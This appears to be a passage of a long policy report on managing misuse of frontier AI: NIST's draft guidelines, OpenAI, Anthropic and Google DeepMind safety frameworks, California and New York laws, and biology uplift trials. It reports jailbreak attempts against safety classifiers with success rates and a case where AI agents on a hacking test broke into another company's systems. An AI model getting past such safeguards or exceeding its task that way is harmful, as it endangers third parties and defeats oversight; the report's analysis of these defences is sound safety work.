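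NIST gives no formula for the size of the margin and only advises making it larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. The first draft defines the margin as the gap between the estimated risk and the most risk the company will tolerate, while the second defines it as the gap between the estimated risk and the expected real-world risk. The first definition is easier to check because a company can write down its limit before it sees the test results. Under the second, the company has to guess how wrong its estimate might be.

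### After release

NIST recommends checking for misuse first with automated tools and then with human reviewers, who can concentrate on the suspicious cases. Companies should also consider practising their response to urgent incidents. They should promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and should pay rewards for reported flaws.

What the company learns about a released model can improve its next forecast, because that model can serve as the proxy for a later one. If the company predicted 120 successful frauds and investigators found 300, it would have a reason to distrust its forecasting method. NIST asks companies to record such comparisons where they have the data.

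Publishing the results helps other developers but could also help criminals. For chemical and biological risks, NIST suggests that companies may be able to publish their general methods and broad categories of attacker. Companies should be more careful with detailed scenarios, pathogen names and attack steps, which they might share only with a small group.

### What changed after the first draft

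NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits comments from more than 70 experts. NIST added long appendices on testing, hacking, and chemical and biological misuse, put more emphasis on marginal risk, and tried to make the guideline more useful to developers of open models. The announcement doesn't link the changes to individual comments, so it is often unclear whose comments led to which changes.

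The biggest change for release decisions was that NIST removed risk thresholds. In the first draft, it had asked companies to set an unacceptable level of risk for each threat profile. Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, argued in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024) that comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold should not determine whether a company releases a model. They wanted NIST to also cover capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

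NIST now asks companies to match expected capabilities with suitable measures and to consider how much risk they tolerate, but it includes no practice on setting capability or risk thresholds. Leaving these out avoids false precision, since the estimates are so uncertain, but it also makes it easier for a company to decide after testing that whatever risk remains is acceptable. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among its five requested changes.

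Other requirements also became softer. The first draft listed cancelling a release as an option if the risk was too high, while the second mentions only modifying or delaying it. NIST originally told developers to rely on independent outside experts for red-teaming, but independence is now one of several factors to consider. The second draft is a better manual, but a company that follows it could end up with weaker limits than under the first.

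Several other organisations sent comments. In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked for objectives covering a model's life from before training until after an incident. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), asked in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for a way to report incidents and for advice on networks of AI agents, where misuse of one system could spread to others.

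| Who commented | Request | What the second draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Clarify which models the guideline covers | The same definition as before |
| Schuett and colleagues | Explain how to estimate risk | Methods for hacking and advice for chemical and biological risks |
| Schuett and colleagues | Recommend "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use | No safety cases, but a request for evidence that planned measures are adequate |
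| Schuett and colleagues | Include advice for cloud providers and companies that build on a model | A new section on these and other groups |
| IAPS | Organise the objectives around a model's life cycle | Seven objectives as before, with a diagram linking them to the life cycle |
| Center for Data Innovation | Include a way to report incidents | Advice to share verified reports with incident databases and other developers, but no central reporting system |
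| Center for Data Innovation | Address misuse that spreads through networks of agents | Some advice on agents used for hacking, but no section on networks of agents |

Because the definition is unchanged, a cautious company might still apply the whole procedure to a fairly harmless model. Schuett and colleagues estimated that at least 180 published models already met the definition's requirements on size and training method, but it was much less clear whether those models performed well enough at dangerous tasks to count. They thought that few, if any, posed serious risks at the time.

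The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The added material for open models is consistent with that. Biosecurity specialists also commented, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The first draft had no separate advice on biological weapons, but the second has a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

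### The guideline's status and the White House accord

There is no sign that NIST has finished the guideline since the second consultation closed. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still calls it a draft in an update labelled March 2026.

The second draft appeared five days before a change of government. Its legal basis included an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended a requirement for companies to share information with the government about their most powerful models (PPC Land, 2026). NIST's AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

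In March 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-4, a report on gaps in monitoring AI systems after release, according to *NIST AI 600-1*, an unofficial reference page. The report covers six kinds of monitoring and identifies human factors as the biggest gap. The same page treats a CAISI initiative from February 2026 as the first sign of future guidance on agents. GovAI's researchers and the Center for Data Innovation had both requested such guidance in 2024.

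The White House has made separate arrangements with developers. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Newsday (2026). The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it.

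In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the administration's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

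The task force met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists what they agreed to do.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
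| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

The accord has deadlines and outside auditors, which NIST's draft lacks. But the controls Reuters describes are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". They would cover a model that breaks into a company's network during a harmless task, but would not obviously cover the fraudster with the false invoices, because his model does what he asks.

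## How frontier developers decide which misuse to guard against

NIST's draft leaves developers to decide which dangerous abilities to look for and how much risk to accept. Frontier developers set out these decisions in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change its framework, but it does not seem to have published a newer version.

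All three cover only the most severe harms, including some that can arise without a malicious user, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work.

### How a misuse gets onto the list

OpenAI has the most explicit test. It closely tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. One is severity, which means the harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The last two columns below are an illustration, not OpenAI's assessment.

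| Criterion | What OpenAI asks | Mass invoice fraud | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Is there a causal path from the ability to severe harm? | Doubtful on that scale | Doubtful on that scale |
| Measurable | Can tests closely track the ability? | Yes | Yes |
| Severe | Could the harm reach OpenAI's definition? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Net new | Was the harm out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or for those people? | Partly, since false invoices are old but writing thousands of convincing ones was expensive | Partly, since photo editing is old but used to take skill |
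| Instantaneous or irremediable | Do people feel the harm at once, or is there no feasible remedy? | Sometimes, though banks can recover some payments | Often, since copies spread faster than victims can remove them |

Because a risk has to meet all five criteria, sexual images would stay off the list however many people they hurt, unless the harm to each victim counted as grave injury. A very severe risk can also be left off because it is hard to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, of abilities that it researches but does not test for at every major release. It cited the physical barriers to building such weapons and the need for classified information to study the subject fully.

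Google DeepMind considers a wide range of risks and picks the areas where its early research indicates that severe harm is most likely. For misuse, these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and "harmful manipulation", meaning large-scale harm by people who misuse a model's ability to manipulate others.

Anthropic's list is the shortest. Its only thresholds specifically for misuse concern chemical and biological weapons. It has none for hacking, and the policy doesn't explain why. Anthropic could cover hacking in the Risk Reports it promises to publish every three to six months, which must give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

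The companies also consult one another. OpenAI takes feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, and Google DeepMind lists the Forum's technical reports among the work that informed its framework. This makes the frameworks easier to compare. But because the companies did not arrive at their thresholds independently, similar thresholds are weak evidence that the thresholds are right.

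### From misuse pathway to threshold

Developers usually call a misuse pathway a "threat model". Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm that way. If criminals can already buy stolen passwords for a power company but can't write software to control its equipment, this threshold would concern help with writing that software, because better help with passwords would change little.

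OpenAI defines two levels of model capability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Developer and area | Where the threshold lies | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Secure the weights and add safeguards against misuse before release |
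| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to equipment | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | As for High above, plus protections against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
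| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or it carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep or improve its filters, access controls, red-teaming, rewards for reported flaws and security |
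| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to such threats |
| Google DeepMind, all three areas | The model has the minimum abilities needed for one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm | Secure the weights, add safeguards and argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable before release |

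Most of these thresholds depend on who is using the model. Anthropic's first threshold describes someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its second describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, lacking only a kind of specialist that may number a few hundred worldwide. A model could cross the first threshold years before the second, or cross the second while its safeguards still stop most novices.

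The baseline a model is compared with matters as much as who is using it. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Because this baseline is fixed, the threshold doesn't rise as models improve across the industry. But OpenAI does consider rival models when it later judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and Google DeepMind considers them when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

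OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing a version that rarely refuses, equipped with the company's best software tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get better performance from it. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should give a warning before a model reaches the critical level.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

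At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report must identify each way harm could happen, name a safeguard against it, and explain how well that safeguard works. OpenAI might argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help, that its monitoring would catch them before they did too much damage, or that it gives access only to people it trusts. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

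GPT-6 Astra was the first model to bring OpenAI to a Critical threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It was already tightening security after agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, new limits on internet access, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

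On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, watched high-risk accounts more closely and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. It released the model two days later.

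In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. About 85 in 1,000 such requests would still get past Astra's own refusals, though separate filters might stop some of them. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and sets a target for each one, but its Preparedness Framework gives no general figure, so it is hard to tell from the framework whether Astra's results are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique written before Astra existed, argued that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

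It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development at the Critical level. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. If Astra reached the threshold on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule it out, the smaller runs are hard to reconcile with a halt. If Astra reached it on 1 September, when OpenAI formally designated it Critical, the new safeguards were already in place. The framework doesn't specify which date counts.

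OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra seems to have been released under the old version. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices.

Who does this work at OpenAI is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

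Google DeepMind leaves itself more room for judgement. It must find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. It recommends a level of security for the weights but can accept a different one, for example if that level matches the security of similar models elsewhere. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest update overall but called its new governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

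### Fraud, sexual images and influence operations

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for fraud, harassment or sexual images of real people. The companies deal with these misuses through usage policies, ordinary safeguards and staff who investigate misuse. Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind refers to Google's AI Principles and wider safety practices.

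This division makes some sense. A company can learn from daily cases of fraud and adjust its filters, but it can't wait for biological attacks to find out which safeguards work. However, the frameworks come with named thresholds, written reports and decisions by senior staff. Usage policies tell customers what they may not do, but they don't usually commit the developer to delay a release because a model has become too good at writing scam messages.

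Influence operations are a borderline case. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, on its public description of how models should behave, and on investigations of influence operations.

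In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. The objection is strongest for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, which might well cause severe harm even if today's political spam does not.

Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws and the EU's code of practice. This framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI's list for regulators is therefore longer than the one it uses in its main internal process.

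### What the companies have loosened

The frameworks have changed often since the start of 2025. Some changes add detail, but several give the companies more freedom.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | The rival would raise the overall risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve |
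| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its current level of security to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger comes from many users getting past its safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry | A careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace |
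| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones | Significant risks may appear before a model reaches a critical level |

Anthropic made the largest change, in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. For more powerful models, it says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

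Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

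In exchange, if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, it must publish its reasoning and describe what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep promises it won't follow. It describes the new reports as a gain in transparency, although they still rely mainly on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, says one of the original aims was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.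 A firm rule against training without safeguards creates that urgency because the company has to finish them or stop. Replacing the rule with a public goal that the company can miss greatly reduces the pressure.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is narrower. Before weakening a safeguard, OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has released such a model, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also has to remain more protective than the rival. But if several companies adopted the same clause, each would only need to be slightly more protective than the least careful one.

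Other developers promise less from the start. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that eight of 12 companies' policies, including Meta's, had conditions for halting development. Those of xAI, Amazon, Cohere and Naver did not. Seven policies committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, and xAI's was not among them. METR records only whether a policy contains an element, so a firm promise and a vague one count the same. The count appears to predate Anthropic's rewrite.

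### What California and New York require

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

A framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigation measures and reviews them before deployment, uses outside assessors, protects its unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. It also has to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't name a standard or require certification. A company could state which parts of ISO/IEC 42001 it uses, and it would be hard to show that this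 was insufficient to comply.

California's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The state's law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people with expert-level help from a model would be catastrophic under the law but would fall short of OpenAI's definition. However, the law covers only certain kinds of incident. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but that provision probably excludes attacks in which a criminal directs each step.

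The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This gives developers some reason to keep their commitments, but they can still make weaker ones. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

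Some companies explain how they comply with the law in a separate document from their main framework. OpenAI (2026) describes its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach but uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses California's definitions in a separate compliance document. A reader needs both documents to find out what a company has promised and which promises a regulator could enforce.

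## Biological weapons: from capability test to deployed safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. Its framework at the time required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the step precautionary and says the company might drop the protections if further tests showed the model did not need them. Anthropic published its test results and most of its reasoning but withheld details that could help an attacker.

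### Why Anthropic could not rule out the danger

The most direct test was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25% and the Claude group 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

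Anthropic put the limit for acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times, and Claude Opus 4 was slightly under it. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Claude score would have meant an uplift of 2.86 times, above the limit. With so few participants, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

| Test | Anthropic's yardstick | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
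| Long virology tasks that the model does itself, with five attempts | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Higher, but so was the previous model |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Beating experts on at least 27 | Beat them on 17 |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | No fixed limit | More dangerous in some areas, but with critical errors |

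Claude Opus 4's results conflict, since it passed the upper mark on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, a test Anthropic considers unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. None of these tests involved laboratory work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) asked soon afterwards whether such tests measure an amateur's chances of making a weapon. Most developers had published even less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed an uplift trial with human participants for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

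Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous and arguing that safeguards control a dangerous model. Anthropic had relied on the first argument for its earlier models, but for Claude Opus 4 it had to show that the safeguards worked.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic expected an attacker without expert training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because the work is difficult and often fails. Such an attacker would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass a model's safeguards for most questions on a subject. It did not set out to block single facts that are already easy to find.

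The framework required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, not stopping every attack. The company argues that nobody can yet quantify the risk reliably. That is probably true, but it also means that Anthropic judged its own compliance with a rule it had written and interpreted itself.

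Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers in real time. Slower programs, which can use more computing power, review conversations afterwards. Outside researchers can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. Developers can also remove dangerous material before training, which matters most for models with downloadable weights.

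### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's classifiers are language models. Their training starts with a written list, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that sorts uses into forbidden, acceptable but close to the danger, and clearly harmless. For example, explaining how vaccines work would be harmless, and helping make a disease more deadly would be forbidden. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers of each kind, and the classifiers learn to tell the kinds apart. If the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new samples.

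The input classifier checks a request before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A user might disguise a request well enough to get past the input classifier, but the answer has to contain the dangerous information to be useful, so the output classifier can still catch it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of its classifiers against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%.

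Much of the later work tried to reduce these drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the conversation, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of computing power, so a lighter classifier checks everything first and passes on only the suspicious cases. This first classifier can use the model's internal activity, which the model already computes while writing its answer. The full system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, but this result is hard to compare with the earlier 4.4%, because the red-teamers were people who could learn from failed attempts.

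### Anthropic's case that the safeguards were enough

The best evidence of how well the original classifiers withstand human attackers comes from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. None of the four took less than an estimated 33 hours, and the average was about 50. At that average, the top reward for a jailbreak works out to $520 an hour, which gives skilled people a reason to report what they find.

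Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with a different system, which used smaller classifiers and had a stricter limit on false alarms. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. In automated tests, the new system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised requests, but all the requests were variations on 25 questions.

Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would be useful. It divided 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. People with an unprotected model did significantly better than people with only the internet. People with a protected model and a working jailbreak did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak had apparently made the model's answers much worse. But groups of eight are too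 small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade answers less.

When someone finds an effective jailbreak, Anthropic can generate variations on it and retrain the classifiers. In one experiment, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

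Anthropic then went through seven ways an attacker might still get help. It expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. It considered the other six unlikely, including finding or buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's access and stealing the weights.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that attackers need help over a long period. One day in every five to ten could mean six to 12 days in a two-month project, which might be enough for dozens of questions. Someone could also get a detailed plan quickly and spend the following months carrying it out. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and says it has no confident view of its likelihood. Its answer on harmless-looking questions that add up to something dangerous is also thin. It considers this route unlikely because it designed the classifiers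 to block such attempts, but that doesn't show that they succeed.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could use a web browser, run code and open a user's files. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its framework, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, the model performed about as well as o3, an earlier model without that label, so the decision seems to have been based more on caution than on a jump in scores.

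OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage filter. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower model reasons about whether the biological content is dangerous. OpenAI could also ban users who broke its rules. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, and explained why in almost the same words.

A company that treats a model as dangerous before the evidence is conclusive avoids a long wait for studies while the model is already on sale. This also makes the threshold less informative, because outsiders learn that the company is worried but not whether the model can help a novice, which takes an experiment to find out.

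### What happened when novices tried

Two studies that used models from about the same time reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, sometimes for as long as 13 hours. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, mostly did one task each, either with or without the models. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

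The largest laboratory trial found no such advantage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the non-profit Active Site, which randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus. They had no instructors, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

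| Measure | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| What forecasters had expected | 12% | 27% |
| What the researchers had planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The forecasts came from a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events). The respondents expected the models to more than double the success rate.

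The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit fits these results best, but a small disadvantage is also possible. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, made a similar comparison, but with ten employees it was too small to show whether the models help.

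Several factors may explain why models do much better on question-and-answer benchmarks than novices do with their help. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many participants may not have used the models well, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on computer-based tasks, where the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them.

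Bad advice also contributed to the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat records and notebooks for one of the Active Site tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, only 29 used a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 16% for the whole group. Some of the others would have failed even with a workable plan, but lack of lab experience was clearly not the only obstacle.

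Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence of how well ASL-3 safeguards work, because Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, only 11% of participants used it, and its classifiers target a much narrower range of information than the study covered.

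### The models of late 2026

The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are probably out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They think future trials may find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor safeguard.

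Newer tests are closer to laboratory work but still do not include novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests models on 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, including unclear images and failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still fell short in some areas.

The system card for a later Claude model includes an uplift trial and expert red-teaming for the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help for well-resourced teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already available. This comparison helps show whether the newest model adds danger, but it does not show how much the models have advanced since Claude Opus 4.

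Repeating the laboratory trial would be the most direct way to find out. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site study at $1.9 million, which is within the range of what major biology benchmarks cost. Time is the greater difficulty. Four people worked on the study for more than a year, and by then several new generations of models had appeared.

### From red-team hours to residual risk

In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, proposed a general method for judging safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 case follows much the same steps.

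| Step | What Anthropic did for ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Define what the safeguards must achieve | Required "significant obstacles" on the likeliest paths, with no figure for acceptable risk |
| Describe the safeguards | Published the main layers |
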